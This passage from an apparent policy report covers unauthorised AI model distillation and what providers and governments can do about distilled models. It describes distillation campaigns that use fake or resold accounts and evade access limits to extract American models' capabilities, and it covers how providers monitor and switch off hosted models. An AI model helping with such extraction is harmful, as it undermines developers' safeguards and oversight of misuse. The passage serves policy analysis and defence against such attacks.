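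Amazon introduced a similar service in December 2024 on Bedrock, its platform for hosting other companies' models as well as its own. A larger model answers the customer's prompts, and Bedrock trains a smaller model from the same family on the answers. If a customer distils one Claude model into another, Anthropic would not normally see what people ask the student, because Amazon does not share prompts and answers with the models' developers. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers only its most capable models, and a distilled student is usually a smaller one.

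A provider that hosts a student model can also shut it down by retiring the underlying model. The customer generally cannot keep running the student elsewhere, because the customer never had the weights.

### A customer who turns to fraud

Suppose a customer asks a large model for 20,000 polite replies to worried bank customers, trains a student model on them, and then uses the student to impersonate banks. The requests look harmless, so the large model's developer has little reason to act when they arrive. What the developer can do later depends mostly on where the student runs.

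| Where the student runs | Who could see the fraudulent requests | Who could switch the student off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's platform | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, but not normally the teacher's developer | Amazon |
| A rented server | Normally only the customer | The customer or the server company |
| The customer's own computer | Only the customer | Only the customer |

The last row is the same whether the teacher was GPT, Claude, R1 or Llama, and nothing the developer could do under its terms would stop the student. OpenAI or Anthropic could close the account that supplied the answers. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids fraud, so Meta could end the customer's licence and demand that the customer delete the model, but it would have no way to check that the customer had done so. R1's MIT licence does not restrict how people use the model, so the customer would not have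 breached it.

A host that can see requests may still miss fraud. Henderson and Lemley note that a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one. Amazon or OpenAI would be more likely to notice a pattern, such as one small customer writing on behalf of thirty banks. Toner lists scams among the common kinds of misuse that American AI companies monitor for. The first warning may come from a victim or a bank, and someone would then have to trace the messages back to the host.

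If the student runs on a private machine, that tracing has to lead to the customer, and the remedy is ordinary law enforcement. This approach has some precedent. San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The models' developers had brought no such cases when Henderson and Lemley wrote, though their licences often forbid this use.

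Shutting down a hosted student may also be only a temporary fix. If the customer saved the 20,000 replies, they can use them to fine-tune an open-weight model at home. This might breach the teacher's terms, but that is unlikely to deter someone already committing bank fraud.

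## Government measures against distilled models already in circulation

Governments, unlike AI companies, can penalise a foreign company without first winning a lawsuit and can make developers disclose what they trained on. In 2026 American officials and lawmakers announced or proposed measures against unauthorised distillation. Most would make it harder or riskier to query American models, and few would affect a distilled model whose weights people have already downloaded.

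### The White House memo

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo, NSTM-4, in which he accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. He also claimed that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That describes the risk loosely, since the student model may never have acquired the teacher's safeguards.

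The memo promised that the administration would share information about distillation with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the perpetrators accountable. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, a column on the national security website Lawfare, Uren (2026) thought these steps reasonable and likely to make some difference, but compared them to earlier steps that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

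Only the White House's promise of accountability could affect a student model after its release, and that promise was vague. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, asked the White House to specify which legal powers it would use. It suggested the Entity List (an export blacklist) and a 2022 law that penalises the theft of American trade secrets. That law raises the same difficulty as a private lawsuit, because a model's answers may not be trade secrets.

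### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Eight days before the memo, US Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. To qualify, the querying must bypass access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer this purpose from the circumstances, including coordinated accounts and queries that fit another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar reasoning to link suspicious traffic to MiniMax.

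Under this definition, a customer who breaks the terms is an attacker even if they use their real name. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that such terms are private contracts, which differ between companies, change often and forbid some conduct that poses little security risk. The bill also reaches beyond China and Russia, because its "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out such an attack. A French start-up that openly used Claude's answers to train a small competing model could be one. The bill would not cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, which Elon Musk acknowledged in court, because xAI is an American company.

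Purchased transcripts may also fall outside the bill, because a company that buys them, as SenseTime allegedly did, has not queried the teacher model. The bill separately targets foreign businesses that knowingly give banned users access to accounts, but a vendor of saved conversations provides only text.

If the bill became law, officials would have 180 days to assess who had carried out attacks. They would also publish a list of the companies and individuals they had found to have done so in the past year. Within 210 days of enactment, a committee of agencies would have to vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, but only for attacks made after the assessment was complete. If the bill were enacted on January 1, 2027, the assessment would be due by June 30 and the vote by July 30. If officials used all the time allowed, the vote would cover 30 days of conduct and none of the campaigns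 that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026.

This timetable gives companies a reason to stop querying the original model, but it doesn't require a penalty for student models they have already trained. The government could still act on older campaigns, because the Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List under existing rules and the bill would let the president impose sanctions for earlier attacks.

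The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the act by 43 votes to 0 on April 22. In June Huizenga proposed attaching the act to what appears to be the annual defence bill. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the definitions and timetable described above, but makes the Commerce Department responsible for the assessment and the public list instead of the State Department.

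The act does not appear to have become law, and it is unclear whether the final defence bill will include it. Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage on November 15 in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, but did not mention the distillation act.

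A Senate bill with the same aim, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, went to the Banking Committee on August 5. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is one of the bill's sponsors, which should help its chances. A milder House bill from October would have the standards agency NIST work with companies on voluntary defences against distillation. The House bill sets no deadline for developing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

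### How the Entity List and sanctions work

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules without a licence, which the department can refuse. The list restricts only what people send to a company, so adding Moonshot would not restrict Americans from downloading Kimi K3.

A listing might not stop queries either. Remler and Hayum, who propose several penalties in a paper for the think tank CNAS, point out that the Commerce Department does not currently treat cloud computing or API answers as items covered by export rules. American developers would still have to screen their customers, and some might turn away a listed company to protect their reputations. But Anthropic already refuses to serve companies in China, and the distillers it accuses allegedly used other people's accounts.

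Zhipu's experience suggests that a listing alone may achieve little. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 over its alleged role in China's military modernisation, not over distillation. Zhipu has since released the open-weight GLM-5.2, and Anthropic alleges that Zhipu sent Claude millions of requests in the summer of 2026. The listing may have made Zhipu's training slower or more expensive, but it did not prevent the release or, if Anthropic is right, the requests.

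Blocking sanctions are more severe. The Treasury freezes a company's property in the United States and forbids Americans to do business with the company or any firm it owns at least half of. Wilful violations can lead to prison. Sanctions on Moonshot would bar the hosting company Fireworks AI from paying it under a commercial arrangement like the one that supplied Cursor.

Sanctions might not bar Americans from using free copies of Kimi. The emergency powers law behind most sanctions exempts trade in "informational materials" such as books and films, and no court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. Even if using the weights became illegal, the Treasury could not see copies running on private machines.

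Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on July 21, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* quotes him saying of the accused companies, "we have the ability to sanction them". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Bessent also said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones.

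If Bessent meant a statistical watermark, Claude is an unlikely source, because Anthropic announced its watermark three weeks later and only for future models. Google has used one in its Gemini app since 2024, so Gemini is a possible source. Bessent may instead have meant looser signs, such as a model giving another model's name as its own, which are much weaker evidence.

The United States does not appear to have listed or sanctioned any company for distillation. In April, a House committee on China called on the Commerce Department to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Hansen was still asking for such listings seven months later.

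### The September advisory

On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, alleging that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The table is based on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

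| Company | Alleged teachers | Alleged students or skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | 18 models, including Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Kimi K3 (from Fable 5) and Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o) |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent work in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent work in Step 4 |
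| Zhipu (as Z.AI) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies went further than most company disclosures by naming which model each distilled model came from. Someone deciding whether to use Kimi K3 can now read an official claim that it was distilled from Fable, although Moonshot had denied in July that distillation produced the model.

It is unclear which DeepSeek models the agencies' allegation covers. The teachers on SecureWorld's list include Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three came out, so they could have contributed only to later updates of V3 and R1. An earlier GPT-4 model could have helped to train the original versions, so the dates do not refute the allegation.

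The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' accusations. For example, it repeats Anthropic's February report that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies may have confirmed this with their own intelligence, but neither SecureWorld nor CyberScoop describes separate evidence. SecureWorld cautions that the advisory's phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is an inference. According to CyberScoop, the agencies believe that Beijing tacitly encourages distillation but does not direct it.

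Most of the recommendations are for companies that run teacher models. The agencies advise them to compare timing and behaviour across accounts, and to look for new customers who immediately use as much as their subscriptions allow. They also call for model developers, cloud providers and routing services to share more information, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies do not say who should organise this or what legal protection the participants would have.

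The most contentious recommendation is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A distiller may train on slightly worse reasoning for weeks, whereas a banned one knows to open another account. But a wrongly suspected customer would not know there was anything to appeal. The agencies say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, which assumes that developers can recognise these people among their users. Since the advisory is public, any heavy user may now wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

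These measures do not change student models that already exist. The advisory may persuade some businesses not to adopt the named companies' models, but it gives the agencies no information about who is running those models.

### China's position

The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusations "pure slander", according to Uren. Chinese officials have also defended distillation as a standard technique, though at the July talks in Chengdu they were open to acting against outright intellectual property theft.

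Distillation is standard practice, as its defenders say, and the American agencies accept this. But they object to fake accounts, evasion of regional limits and broken terms. If China's regulator gave developers the guidance they have requested on this distinction, the guidance might deter queries better than an American listing, because the regulator can inspect and punish companies in China. But it has little obvious reason to be strict while Chinese companies benefit.

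The Chinese government may also try to control its own companies' models. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from some leading Chinese laboratories. Such limits would not affect copies that people abroad had already saved.

### Changing the incentive to distil

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to change the incentives behind distillation, even if they make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. Suppose a company can collect training data by distillation for $2 million, while producing equally good data independently would cost $50 million. Defences that raise the cost of distillation tenfold, to $20 million, would still leave it $30 million cheaper.

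A penalty could deter a company from distilling even without better defences. In the same example, a 10% chance of sanctions that would cost the company $500 million adds $50 million to the expected cost of distillation, making it the more expensive choice. The effect depends on how likely the company thinks sanctions are and how much business it would lose. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, is more exposed than a start-up with no American property. A threat also loses force if the government doesn't carry it out, and it has reasons to hesitate. Before a planned presidential visit to Beijing, an analyst quoted in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* suggested that Trump might not want to upset relations with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

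Remler and Hayum propose raising the penalties in steps. The government would first sanction the businesses that resell access to American models, and forbid American companies to provide AI services to named Chinese developers. If the developers continued, the Treasury would freeze their property. This approach would give the developers something to lose at each step and forbid the API access that an Entity List designation may leave legal. Account resellers can reappear under new names, so Remler and Hayum also want American companies to check new intermediaries for the same staff, servers or payment channels.

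Remler and Hayum also want better detection, since a company that does not expect to be caught will not worry much about the penalty. American companies hesitate to exchange information partly because of competition law and a law that protects customers' communications. Remler and Hayum ask the government to clarify that these laws allow companies to share warning signs, including hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so the companies would need a type that gives similar codes to similar prompts.

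Fedasiuk argues that the government should punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself. Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and would protect two or three large laboratories while harming everyone else. Targeting fraud is better than using the House bill's definition, which also covers openly breaking a company's terms. The government would still have to work out which company was behind the fraudulent accounts.

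Uren considers chip export controls the government's most effective tool and was disappointed that the April memo did not mention them. The controls limit the computing power a distiller has for training, whatever data it has obtained. Uren says DeepSeek's V4 model came out late because the company first tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips. DeepSeek then returned to Nvidia chips for training but used Huawei chips to run the finished model. Chip controls may therefore delay a new distilled model more than they restrict the use of an existing one.

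Congress and the Commerce Department have moved faster on chips than on distillation. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that since November 19 the department has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. One of the three bills that Eastland describes would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither measure affects someone elsewhere who runs a downloaded model on hardware they already own.

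### Making developers name their teachers

Disclosure rules apply to the developer of the student model. The European Union's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, includes a question about whether the company used AI-generated data that it created or commissioned. If so, the company should name any general-purpose models on the market that produced the data. Open-weight developers must also publish the summary, although the Act exempts many of them from some other paperwork.

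California's training data law, which took effect in January 2026, requires less than the EU template. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it. Thinking Machines Lab's formal documents mention synthetic data without naming Kimi, which might be enough in California, but the EU template would require the name.

The template also has gaps. A company that buys transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude might list them as third-party data without mentioning Claude, because nobody created them on the company's behalf. For the same reason, a developer that accidentally collects chatbot answers along with other web pages might not mention the chatbot. A developer that used fake accounts to distil a model also has an obvious reason not to name that model.

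In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary yet, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. To show that a summary was false, the Commission would need training records, a statistical test or the teacher's logs. A positive statistical test might justify a request for the developer's records, even if it could not support a fine alone.

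Anyone who read an honest summary, including businesses that would never see a request log, could learn which model a student was distilled from, but not who later downloaded the student.

### Weights already on American computers

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among its examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the use of these models a security risk and warned that replacing them later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models as alternatives.

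The most direct attempt to restrict the use of weights that companies already have uses government contracts, which can prohibit suppliers from using certain models. A supplier that lies about its compliance risks losing the contract and paying damages. Suppliers would have to find out what models they were running, so the government would not have to monitor every computer.

Some contractors would struggle to find out whether a model they use derives from a Chinese one. A contractor using Cursor's Composer 2, for example, could not have known at first that it was running a version of Kimi. A ban would also have to define what counts as derived from a Chinese model. If it covered only models built on Chinese weights, it would exclude Composer 2 but allow Inkling, which was trained partly on Kimi's answers.

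The proposal is also a poor way to target distilled models, because it depends on a model's nationality rather than how its developer trained it. It would exclude a Chinese model even if it wasn't distilled from an American one, and would allow an American model distilled from Claude without permission.

The table shows what each measure could do if the government carried it out. The Deterring Act and the contract ban are still proposals.

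| Measure | Deters queries | Reveals ancestry | Reveals use | Stops use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April memo | Slightly | No | No | No |
| Deterring Act's public list | Somewhat | Names companies, not models | No | No |
| Entity List | Somewhat | No | No | No |
| Blocking sanctions | Potentially a lot | No | No | Paid services, but probably not private copies |
| September advisory | Somewhat | Yes, if the allegations are right | No | No |
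| Chip controls | No | No | No | Limits large services that lack chips |
| EU training summary | Slightly | Yes, if the developer is honest | No | No |
| Federal contract ban | No | Only if contractors must trace it | To the government, for its contractors | In federal work and sensitive infrastructure |

Some people in Washington would go further and ban Chinese models from American infrastructure, according to Fedasiuk. Others, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, want American companies to remain free to use them. A general ban could make hosting companies such as Amazon remove Kimi and DeepSeek, which would stop many ordinary customers from using them. But anyone could keep a copy or download one from abroad, and those with the strongest reasons to avoid scrutiny would be the least likely to comply. They would run the models on their own machines, where no hosting company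 could detect misuse.
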